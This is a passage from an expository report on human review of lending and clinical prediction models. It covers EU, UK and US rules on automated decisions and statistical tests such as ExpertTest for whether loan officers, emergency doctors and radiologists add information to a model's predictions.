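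The last reply is that somebody should be responsible for a decision that seriously affects another person. Having to answer for a decision can make people more careful, as the Zhejiang officers seem to have been once their evaluation depended on past defaults. But a company still has its legal duties when it uses a model, so it can be held responsible even if no employee reviews the model's decisions. An employee who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may also have little influence over them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Responsibility may do more good if it falls on the people who choose the model's target and thresholds.

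### Advice from a banker and a model

An experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks suggests that a person can affect the outcome without improving the prediction. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied advice to customers who could invest in personal loans to other people. They trained a model on about a million past loans from an online lending platform, using seven facts about each loan, including its size and interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. The model's AUC was 0.71.

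The researchers then asked 27 experienced bankers to advise on ten loans each. The bankers saw the same seven facts as the model, so they had no private information about the borrowers. They first rated the risk and recommended for or against investing, then saw the model's risk rating and gave their final advice. The researchers randomly picked one recommendation each banker made before seeing the rating and one made after, and paid ten euros for each that was correct.

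The bankers' final recommendations agreed with the model's 70% of the time. Their accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower than the model's, which could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not make the advice worse. But the study had so few bankers, and only 24 loans in total, that it can't rule out a loss of several points or a small gain.

In the second stage, 130 of the bank's customers received 100 euros to invest in each of ten loans, and made each decision once before and once after seeing the advice. The researchers told some customers that the advice came from an AI system, and others that it came from a banker who had worked with one. On the four loans where both groups received identical advice, customers followed it 68% of the time when they thought it came from the AI system alone and 79% when they thought a banker was involved. After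 adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement made customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice across all ten loans.

The customers do not seem to have expected a banker and a model together to be more accurate. A third group received the joint advice but heard only about the banker, and followed it about as often as those who heard about both. The banker's involvement also made the clearest difference for riskier loans. In a later online experiment, 100 participants all received the same advice and heard that it was right about 70% of the time. The results suggested people followed the banker more because they felt more comfortable trusting a person.

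Trusting the advice helped customers here because it was correct for seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers who heard about both the banker and the model had payoffs about 45% higher than those who heard only about the model, though that figure depends heavily on which ten loans the customers saw. They warn that the same trust could harm customers if the advice were poor.

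The bankers therefore contributed something of value to customers, but it was not information or, as far as the study can show, better processing of information. Its value also did not depend on whether the bankers had improved the advice. A bank could get much of the same effect by having an employee sign whatever the model produced. Laws that require human involvement have to distinguish such a signature from a real review.

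### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if another law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

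European data protection authorities have advised that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Article 22 therefore mainly requires that the reviewer have authority. The reviewer need not have any information that the model lacks, although applicants can provide some when they exercise their right to express a point of view. The reviewer may exercise judgement, but is not required to weigh the outcomes differently from the model's designers.

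The EU's Court of Justice made this rule harder to avoid in December 2023. A bank had refused a person a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

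After this ruling, a lender cannot rely on an employee making the final decision, because the law considers how much influence the score has. A bank where a low score almost always leads to a refusal would probably fall under Article 22. A lender like the one in Zhejiang probably would not, if it were in Europe, since its officers override the model so often. But a reviewer may agree with a model nearly every time because it is nearly always right, and from the outside this looks the same as approving everything without reading it. A lender that wanted to prove its reviewers' independence might encourage them to override the model more often, even if that led to worse decisions.

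The EU's AI Act is more specific about what a reviewer should be able to do. It classes models that assess individuals' creditworthiness as *high-risk*, along with many AI systems that are medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, the lender or hospital using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

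These articles require overseers to have authority and to understand the model. They don't require overseers to have private information about the borrower or patient, or a person to decide each case. Oversight is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so an overseer has some reason to consider harms that the model's designers ignored, which is a form of judgement. The duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

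Human review can also put people at a disadvantage. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Unequal Uncertainty* under British law, which also treats human involvement as a main safeguard. They imagine a lender that hides the model's prediction from its staff whenever the prediction is too uncertain. Groups with little credit history receive uncertain predictions more often, so their applications would more often go to a slower review by officers whose decisions vary and who are no better able than the model to know who will repay. They argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. They prefer a system that always shows the prediction and adds a yellow flag when it is uncertain, though they accept that this may not improve decisions.

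Their proposal's measure of uncertainty is highest when the predicted risk is 50%. But a lender with a limit of 16.7% faces its closest decisions near 16.7%, where the measure is much lower. Even the choice of which cases to send for review therefore depends on how the lender values the possible outcomes.

### Reasons for refusal in US lending

American law takes a different approach to credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require a lender that refuses an applicant either to give the specific main reasons or to tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The rule is the same whether a person or a model made the decision, and the lender does not have to involve a person.

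The rule therefore requires none of the three things from a reviewer. It gives applicants information they can use to correct a mistake or improve their chances next time. It may also discourage some overrides made for weaker reasons, because an officer who refuses someone the model accepted needs a reason the lender can put in writing, and "seemed nervous" would be hard to defend.

It is harder to give accurate reasons for a decision when the model uses thousands of variables. If 200 of them each raised the predicted risk slightly, a short list of the main reasons may be true but explain very little of the decision. It would also give the applicant little to dispute.

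### Clinical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that supports doctors' decisions can count as one. A law passed in 2016 exempts such software if it meets four conditions. The FDA (2026) explained how it interprets them in new guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which is not legally binding:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG.
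2. It works with medical information about a patient or with other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or makes recommendations, and is not meant to replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Under the fourth condition, the doctor should not only have authority but also be able to understand the basis of a recommendation and reach their own conclusion, which this report calls processing. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers make this possible by stating the intended patients and the required inputs, and by describing in plain language how they built and tested the software. The third condition uses "judgement" in its wider, everyday sense. Neither condition requires the doctor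 to have facts that the software lacks.

The conditions apply to the product and its intended use, and do not require doctors to check anything. Software that fails them is still legal, but it remains a device, which the FDA can regulate directly. For example, a model that finds atrial fibrillation in a normal-looking ECG fails the first condition. This makes sense because no cardiologist could confirm the finding from the same tracing, and testing the model itself offers better protection.

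Some of the FDA's examples follow a similar logic. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. It would enforce them if the software predicted an event within the next 24 hours, when a doctor would have less time to think, or if it used genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation.

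The exemption therefore suits software that uses a modest number of familiar facts. The models that Mullainathan and Obermeyer built for heart tests use hundreds of variables. A doctor could read a description of such a model and still be unable to repeat its calculation for one patient. The more a model's advantage comes from having more information, the harder it is for a doctor to review its recommendations independently.

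### Green's criticism of oversight requirements

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of models in government. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could overrule a model, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them, citing evidence that reviewers often miss a model's errors. He also argued that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty model more easily if it promises that a person will check the results, and it can blame that person when something goes wrong.

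Green wanted to shift most of the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting a model, an agency would have to show that using one was appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed oversight would work. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Green's criticism is most convincing when a policy relies on a reviewer to notice errors unaided. It applies less well to appeals, because a person who contests a decision can point out the error and supply the missing fact. Defenders of human review can also reply that if banks no longer had to offer it, they might not replace this weak safeguard with better testing. Sargeant and colleagues share many of Green's doubts about reviewers, but say they are not arguing for automated decisions over human ones, and look for ways to make human involvement work better.

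Green's proposal and the right to an appeal also deal with different mistakes. An institution that had to justify its choice of target before using a model might have discovered that cost was a poor measure of illness. Doctors reviewing one patient at a time were unlikely to discover this. But a lender would not learn from a review of the model as a whole that a particular applicant was the plaintiff in a lawsuit.

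## How to test whether an expert adds information

A lender or hospital deciding how much power to give its experts may want to know whether they have information that its model lacks. The simplest test compares how well the experts and the model predict. This shows which should decide if only one can, but not whether the experts have anything to add.

### Why comparing accuracy does not settle the question

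Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain the difficulty with an example in which an outcome Y depends on two facts and some luck:

Y = X + U + noise.

Suppose Y is how well a borrower's business will do next year, compared with the average. X is what the recorded data show about Y, and both the model and the loan officer see it. U is what the officer learned about Y in an interview, and the model lacks it. X ranges from −2 to 2 and U from −1 to 1. The model uses X as well as anyone could, so its forecast is X. The officer notices only whether X and U are good or bad, and adds 1 for each good one and subtracts 1 for each bad one. The officer's mood then adds a random error to this forecast.

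The model's average squared error is 1.33, and the officer's is 2.67, or 1.92 after the best possible rescaling. But the officer's forecasts depend partly on U, so they contain information that no model could get from X. If a lender removed the part of the officer's forecast that comes from X and added a quarter of the remainder to the model's forecast, the error would fall from 1.33 to about 1.21.

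A hypothetical second officer skips the interview and forecasts only from whether X is good or bad, with the same random error. This officer's average squared error is also 2.67, but only the officer who held the interview could improve the model's forecasts.

An officer who beats the model does not necessarily have private information either, because the model may process X badly.

### One hundred patients with the same record

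Alur and colleagues therefore ask a different question: among cases that look the same to the model, does the expert's forecast still help to predict the outcome? They start from the null hypothesis that it does not, and look for evidence against it. With Ŷ for the expert's forecast, the hypothesis is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that the outcome and the forecast are statistically independent among cases with the same X. This is also the condition under which Blackwell's theorem allows a lender to ignore its officer's opinion.

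Suppose 100 emergency patients have identical records. Doctors admit 40 of them to hospital and send 60 home, and 20 of the 100 later do badly. If the doctors had no extra information, about 40% of those 20 patients, or 8, would be among the 40 they admitted. The number could differ by chance, and 10 or more would occur about 22% of the time. But suppose it is 14:

| | Did badly | Did well |
|---|---|---|
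| Admitted | 14 | 26 |
| Sent home | 6 | 54 |

Chance would produce 14 or more only about 0.3% of the time, so this is strong evidence that the doctors knew something not in the record.

The doctors are still less accurate than a model could be. They made 32 mistakes by admitting 26 patients who did well and sending home 6 who did badly. A model has to treat all 100 patients alike, but it would make only 20 mistakes if it sent everyone home.

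### How ExpertTest works

Real patients seldom come in groups of 100 with the same record. Alur and colleagues designed a procedure called ExpertTest that needs only pairs:

1. Pair up cases whose model inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Calculate the expert's loss on these cases, such as the number of mistakes.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two forecasts, so that each case has the forecast meant for the other. Then calculate the loss again.
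4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, for example 1,000.
5. Count how often the swapped forecasts do at least as well as the real ones, with ties broken at random.

If the expert has no extra information, their real forecasts should be no more accurate than forecasts swapped between cases that look identical to the AI. If swapping almost always makes the forecasts less accurate, the expert could tell the cases apart.

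With yes-or-no decisions, a swap changes the number of mistakes only if the doctors admitted just one of the two patients and only one did badly, so most swaps have no effect. If the 100 patients above form 50 random pairs, a swap would add mistakes in about 8 pairs and remove them in about 2. Swapped decisions would then match or beat the real ones about 3% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the 0.3% from counting the whole group, because pairing ignores many of the possible comparisons, but pairing also works when only a few patients share each record.

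### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied ExpertTest to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Emergency doctors have to decide whether such patients can go home, and guidelines recommend using the Glasgow-Blatchford score to help. The score runs from 0 to 23 and is based on nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted. Patients who score 0 or 1 can usually go home safely.

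The researchers treated each admission as a forecast that the patient would do badly. A patient did badly if they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of the patients did badly. The table compares the doctors' decisions with two simple rules.

| Who goes into hospital | Share of all patients | Correct decisions | Share of bad outcomes caught | Share of other patients sent home |
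|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone who scores above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone who scores above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Both rules made more correct decisions than the doctors. Yet among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' two decisions within each pair would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. Chance alone would almost never produce such an uneven split, so the doctors could distinguish patients whom the score could not. For example, they may have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but are not part of the score.

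A swap would have changed nothing in the other 956 pairs, often because the doctors had admitted both patients. The test therefore gives strong evidence that the doctors had extra information, but does not show how useful that information was.

### Why nine inputs are a low bar

The result holds for every model that uses only those nine inputs, however sophisticated it is. It does not carry over to a model with more. If blood thinners explain the doctors' advantage, a hospital could remove much of it by giving the model each patient's list of medicines. (The list may be missing for people who have rarely seen a doctor.)

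Researchers have already built models with more inputs. *Machine learning in the assessment and management of acute gastrointestinal bleeding* describes a review of 14 studies whose models used between four and 50 variables. *A Clustering-Based Machine Learning Approach for Mortality Prediction in Gastrointestinal Bleeding* describes a 16-variable model that was tested in a health system whose data had not been used to train it. The model predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Glasgow-Blatchford score. The score therefore leaves a lot of room for improvement, but the result does not show that the larger model would have captured what the emergency doctors knew.

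ExpertTest is hard to apply to a model that uses the whole record, because too few patients have similar records. Even with nine inputs, a sample of 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups with identical records, most with only a handful of members. When Alur and colleagues used exact blood pressures and laboratory values instead of the score's broad bands, none of their pairs matched perfectly. Among the 1,000 closest pairs, 36 swaps added mistakes and 6 removed them, a result similar to the one with the broad bands.

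Near matches can produce false positives, though. In one simulation, Alur and colleagues created 500 cases with three variables and an expert who had no private information. When they paired every case, the test wrongly found extra information every time. The paired cases differed slightly in X, and the expert's forecasts reflected those differences.

The test can also miss an expert who does add information, especially when the sample is small. In another simulation, the recorded data were useless and the expert had some private information. With 1,200 cases, the test could usually detect an expert who was right about 60% of the time, but with 200 cases the expert had to be right about 75% of the time. If a small clinic runs the test and finds nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that its doctors add no information.

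### Groups that no available model can tell apart

Researchers who cannot find enough identical cases can train one model on the recorded data and another on the same data plus the expert's forecast. If the second model predicts new cases better, the forecast improved the predictions, but this may only be because the first model made poor use of the recorded data.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, make this dependence on the model explicit. They choose a class of models, such as all those a hospital could realistically run, and sort cases into groups within which none of these models is much use. They call such a group *algorithmically indistinguishable*. Formally, every model f in the class must satisfy

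|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group,

where the covariance measures how closely the model's predictions follow the outcomes, and α is a small number. The patients in a group can have different records, as long as no model in the class can use the differences to predict who will do badly.

The researchers then check whether the expert's forecasts follow the outcomes within each group. If they do, predictions based on the group and the expert's forecast can beat every model in the class. The average squared error within a group will be lower by at least

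4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α.

For the 100 patients with identical records, α is zero because no model can distinguish them. The covariance is 0.14 − 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.06, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.0144. The actual improvement is slightly larger, at 0.015. Predicting a 20% risk for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.160, and predicting 35% for the patients the doctors admitted and 10% for the rest reduces it to 0.145.

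*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the same bleeding patients. Its class contained every decision tree that sorts patients using at most three questions in a row about the nine inputs or the score. This left 7 groups to examine instead of 669. The doctors' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within these groups, so none of the trees could replace what the doctors knew.

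Adding the doctors' decisions slightly reduced the average squared error, from 0.144 to 0.136, on 724 patients whom the researchers had set aside. This difference could be due to chance.

The groups may be more useful for deciding when to ask a doctor. Alur and colleagues describe a rule that leaves one of the seven groups to doctors and automates the other 86% of decisions. It would have admitted 53.6% of the patients who did not have bad outcomes, instead of 77.0%. But it would have caught 97.4% of the bad outcomes instead of 99.7%. Guidelines call for at least 99%, so a hospital would probably not accept the rule.

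Three questions is a low limit. A larger class of models would make the test stronger, but the researchers would need more patients to form reliable groups.

### What the information is worth

Like the loan officer's warnings in the earlier example, the doctors' extra information may be too weak to change a decision. Suppose a hospital thinks that sending home a patient who then does badly is just as bad as admitting one who does well. It should admit only patients whose risk of doing badly is above 50%. The doctors' decisions separate patients with a 35% risk from patients with a 10% risk, so the hospital would send all 100 patients home whether or not it used those decisions.

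Now suppose the hospital considers a missed patient five times as bad as an unnecessary admission. The limit falls to 1/6, or about 17%. If the hospital knows only that each patient has a 20% risk, it should admit all 100, 80 of them unnecessarily. If it follows the doctors, it has 26 unnecessary admissions and 6 missed patients, which is as bad as 26 + 6 × 5 = 56 unnecessary admissions. The doctors' information is therefore worth the equivalent of 24 fewer unnecessary admissions, or 0.24 per patient.

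Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, turn this reasoning into a general measure. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each outcome follows each piece of information and always picks the best action. If R(V) is this person's average payoff after seeing information V, then

value of V = R(V) − R(no information).

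Researchers can measure how much V adds to a set of decisions D by calculating R(D and V) − R(D), where R is the average payoff from choosing the best action given the information in parentheses. To estimate this, they train one predictor on D alone and another on D and V together, choose the best action according to each, and compare the average payoffs. D can be the expert's decisions and V the model's predictions, or the other way round.

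In one demonstration, Guo and colleagues compared radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays with the predictions of five image models, using blood tests for heart problems as the correct answer. For every model, the reports and predictions were more useful together than either was alone.

Guo and colleagues' other demonstration used an earlier study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were *deepfakes*, meaning fakes made with AI. The participants answered with and without a model's prediction. The researchers defined the attainable value as what the ideal decision-maker could achieve with the participants' answers, the model's predictions and seven hand-labelled features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

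| Information | Share of attainable value |
|---|---|
| The model's predictions | about 65% |
| People's answers without the model | about 15% |
| People's answers with the model | about 30% |

These figures measure how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the answers, even badly calibrated ones, rather than how often the answers were right. People's final answers contained less than half as much useful information as the model's predictions, so people lost much of that information when they combined the predictions with their own impressions.

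The participants were members of the public recruited online, so the 15% is weak evidence about trained experts. The attainable value is only an estimate of what someone could learn from the videos, because it reduces each video to seven labels.

The measure can also show what people are overlooking. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's answers more than it would have improved the model's predictions, which suggests that people used this clue less than the model did.

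Guo and colleagues also tested whether the measure can identify the more helpful of two models. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices with one of two equally accurate models. One model used two facts that the participants could not interpret, so its predictions could add more to their estimates. The measure correctly identified this model as more helpful, but the advantage was small. That model reduced participants' average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other model.

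### When past decisions hide the outcomes

Selective labels can make ExpertTest impossible to run. If a lender has outcomes only for loans its officers approved, swapping two decisions changes nothing because both are approvals. The lender could test a more detailed opinion, such as the officer's risk rating for each approved borrower, but this would not show whether the refusals were right.

Missing outcomes also distort direct comparisons. Suppose 100 applicants look identical to the model and 20 of them would default. An officer interviews them all and approves 50, of whom 5 default. Of the 50 the officer refuses, 15 would have defaulted. A model trained on the approved loans estimates the risk for such applicants at 10% rather than the true 20%, and a check against past loans seems to confirm this estimate.

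If the lender now dismisses the officer and approves all 100, 20% of them default. The model's apparent accuracy depended on the officer's interviews. A lender who gains 12 from each good loan and loses 60 on each bad one would have expected to earn an average of 4.8 per loan, but instead loses an average of 2.4 per loan.

Medical researchers have long known a similar problem as *verification bias*. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients receive the definitive test. The problem remains when the decision is automated. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers who accept only people who score above a threshold, and so never observe the outcomes of the people their model rejects.

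Statisticians can fill in missing outcomes if they assume that people with the same recorded data have the same risk, whether or not the officer approved them. But this is the null hypothesis of ExpertTest, with the approval treated as the officer's forecast, so researchers who assume it have already assumed that the officer has no private information, which is what they wanted to find out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers decision-makers who may see more than the recorded data. Without the assumption of equal risk, its method can generally give only a range of possible answers.

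In 2017, the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution that uses differences between officers. Suppose a lender assigns applicants to officers at random, and a lenient officer approves 90 out of 100 while a strict one approves 70. The model can pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient officer's 90 borrowers as further refusals. The lender can then compare the default rate of the remaining 70 with that of the strict officer's 70, because the outcomes of all these loans are on record.

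In some cases, no other decision-maker can supply the missing outcome. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' opinions about what would have happened to such patients. These opinions may help train a model, but they are a poor standard for testing whether the experts are right.

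The bleeding study, like the Danish antibiotics study, largely avoided the problem. Its researchers could see what happened to patients who were sent home if those patients later returned to a hospital in the same system. They counted patients who went elsewhere as having done well, which may have made the doctors' decisions to send people home look better than they were.

### When the decision changes the outcome

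ExpertTest assumes that the expert's forecast does not affect the outcome, but admitting a patient can affect it. Suppose two bleeding patients have the same risk and a doctor admits only one. That patient may receive urgent treatment, which the study counts as a bad outcome, partly because a specialist is nearby. The other patient's bleeding may stop at home. Under the test, the doctor would then appear to have foreseen the difference, although the admission caused it.

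Alur and colleagues think such errors were less likely in these hospitals because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on treatment. They accept that their method does not deal with the problem in general. In other settings, the bias can hide an expert's skill. If a doctor correctly admits a patient in danger and the treatment works, the record shows that the patient did well, which makes the admission look unnecessary.

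*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts ExpertTest to college advisers, who try to change students' results rather than predict them. The adapted test checks whether advisers' actions are related to later results among students with the same administrative data. Such a relation is necessary to show that advisers use their own knowledge to choose whom to help, but it is not enough, because effective help would improve students' results even if advisers chose students at random.

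### Private information, processing and judgement

A hospital that knows only a model's score, and not the inputs behind it, can still run ExpertTest by pairing patients with the same score. In the bleeding study, this gave almost the same result as before, with 36 swaps adding mistakes and 3 removing them among 1,000 pairs. But two patients can have the same score for different reasons, one because of abnormal blood tests and the other because of fainting and heart failure. A doctor who treats them differently may simply be using the nine facts better than the model does. Ribers and Ullrich's measure, which compares the doctor's error with the model's, has the same ambiguity.

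The study by Alur, Raghavan and Shah contains a clear case of better processing. Eight image models and three radiologists checked 500 chest X-rays for a partly or fully collapsed lung. All eight models classified 148 of them (29.6%) as showing a collapse. The published percentages imply that 42 of those 148 patients did not have one, and one radiologist correctly ruled out a collapse in 18 of the 42. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information about the patients.

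That radiologist also missed 17 of the 106 real cases, and so got 107 of the 148 patients right, compared with 106 for the models. Whether this is a real improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to report one that isn't there. The answers counted as correct came from a vote of five other radiologists, which may favour people who read X-rays the way those five do.

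The remedy depends on which advantage the expert has. A better model trained on the same kind of X-ray might learn to do what the radiologists did. But no amount of training would let a model determine from the Glasgow-Blatchford score's nine inputs whether a patient takes blood thinners.

None of these methods measures judgement. When decisions and outcomes are both yes or no, ExpertTest gives the same result no matter how the hospital weighs a missed patient against an unnecessary admission, because any swap that changes the number of errors adds or removes one of each kind. Guo and colleagues' measure depends on these weights, but someone has to choose them first.

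Good judgement can look like a lack of information. A doctor might admit one of two patients at equal risk because she lives alone and is afraid to go home. This decision counts as random noise in ExpertTest, and it has no value in Guo and colleagues' measure unless someone has already included her fear in the payoffs.

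## Whether people can combine their information with the model's

Experts who have private information still need to combine it with the model's prediction. Participants in the deepfake study did this badly, but they were untrained members of the public. An experiment with professional radiologists is a better guide to how experts perform, and it measured the effects of extra facts and a model's predictions separately.

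### Radiologists with and without a model

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of former Stanford patients. (Nikhil Agarwal is not the Ajay Agrawal who helped develop the theory of prediction and judgement.) The researchers used CheXpert, a model trained on about 224,000 X-rays, to estimate the probability of each of several conditions from the image alone.

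Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists also saw the model's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can help when an image is ambiguous. For example, a cloudy area in the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely, while cancer is more likely without a cough.

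The radiologists gave a probability for each condition and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Most saw each patient once, but 68 assessed the same patients with and without the predictions. This let the researchers see how a prediction changed a radiologist's reading of the same image. About half of the 68 waited at least two weeks before seeing a patient again, so that they would not rely on memory of their earlier answer.

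Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the judgments of five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the history, as the correct answers. The researchers counted a condition as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%.

By this standard, the model had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. In an earlier version of the paper, with 180 radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that it was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them. Statistically combining the radiologists' own answers with the model's predictions gave an AUC of 0.88, so the two together could have done somewhat better than the model alone.

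Seeing the history brought the radiologists' probabilities about 4% closer to the correct answers. The improvement was less than one percentage point, but it came from facts the model did not have. Part of it may reflect how the researchers set the standard, since radiologists who read the same history as the specialists are more likely to agree with them. The main results still held under a standard based on the other participants' answers.

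Seeing the model's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. They did take the predictions into account, since the gap between their probabilities and the model's shrank by 18%. They also spent about 4% longer on each patient. Lack of preparation is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers had described the model's record and shown everyone fifty examples of its output, and about 60% of the radiologists had used AI tools before. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

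Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped when the model gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own, but reduced the accuracy of those who had confidently ruled out a condition.

Blackwell's theorem rules out such losses for someone who uses information correctly, so the radiologists must have made mistakes in combining the predictions with what they already knew.

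It is unclear which radiologists a hospital should give predictions to. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the answers of the 68 radiologists who had read patients more than once. Those who were less accurate to begin with gained more from the predictions, as did those who were better *calibrated*, meaning that conditions they called 70% likely were present about 70% of the time. But Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of their data, by Yu and colleagues, in which neither a radiologist's characteristics nor their initial accuracy predicted the gain.

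### Automation neglect and correlation neglect

Two mistakes together fit the radiologists' answers best:

- *Automation neglect* is giving the model's evidence too little weight compared with one's own. The opposite mistake is *automation bias*.
- *Correlation neglect* is treating the model's evidence as independent of one's own when the two overlap.

Correlation neglect is easiest to explain with odds, which are the probability that a patient has a disease divided by the probability that they do not. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have the disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A doctor sees something on the X-ray that multiplies the odds by 4, and the model's output is also evidence that multiplies them by 4. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become

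1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9,

which is a risk of 64%. But if the doctor and the model have both picked up the same faint shadow, the shadow should count only once. The odds are then 4/9 and the risk is 31%. A doctor who multiplies by 4 twice in this case has counted one shadow as two.

To measure automation neglect, Agarwal and colleagues describe an expert's answer with two weights:

log(reported odds) = d × log(odds from the expert's own evidence) + b × log(factor from the model).

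An expert who combines the evidence correctly has b = d = 1 and uses a factor that includes only what the model adds to the expert's own evidence. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d. In the 2023 version, Agarwal and colleagues estimated d at 1.10 and b at 0.29, so the radiologists gave their own evidence about the right weight and the model's evidence less than a third of the right weight. The equation also fitted the radiologists' answers best when the factor made no allowance for overlap between the model's evidence and their own.

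The next table applies these estimates to the example, with d rounded to 1. In the middle row, half of the model's evidence is new, so it should multiply the odds by 2.

| How much of the evidence is shared | Correct risk | Risk if the doctor counts both in full | Risk if the doctor also underweights the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% | 40% |
| Half | 47% | 64% | 40% |
| All | 31% | 64% | 40% |

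A doctor who makes both mistakes estimates the risk at 40% in every row, which is much too low when the model's evidence is new and too high when it is not. Suppose the hospital orders a further test whenever the risk is above 35%. If all the evidence is shared, the doctor would rightly have skipped the test before seeing the prediction, but would wrongly order it afterwards.

Automation neglect cannot cause this kind of harm on its own. A doctor who allows for the overlap but underweights what is new starts at 31% and moves only part of the way towards the correct risk. If this changes the doctor's decision, the new decision is the right one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds for anyone whose only mistake is automation neglect.

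Persuading doctors to trust an accurate model may therefore make their estimates less accurate. In the bottom row of the table, if a doctor learned to give the model full weight but still did not notice the overlap, their risk estimate would rise from 40% to 64%, when the correct risk is 31%.

*AI adoption by human experts* found both mistakes in a different task, an experiment in which primary care physicians assessed written cases before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. Some were told that the signal came from an AI tool and others that it was a dipstick test result, although both signals were equally accurate. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI signal than to the dipstick result, and about a third largely ignored the tool. When physicians saw the AI signal along with another that repeated the same information, they counted that information twice.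 Overall, the tool led them to prescribe more antibiotics.

### How overlap changes the value of a model's help

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of when correlation neglect makes a model's help harmful. In this theory, the effect of the help is the value of what the model adds to the person's own knowledge, minus the losses from the person's mistakes in using it. The help does harm when the losses exceed that value.

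Both parts depend on the *overlap*, which is the share of the model's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. Amin and colleagues worked out who should decide as a model improves:

- **Low overlap.** Even a weak model helps, so the person should decide with its help. Once the model is good enough, it does better alone.
- **Intermediate overlap.** A weak model does harm because people count shared evidence twice, so the person should decide without it. A better model is worth showing to the person, and a better one still should decide alone.
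- **High overlap.** The person should never decide with the model's help. The best arrangement goes straight from the person alone to the model alone.

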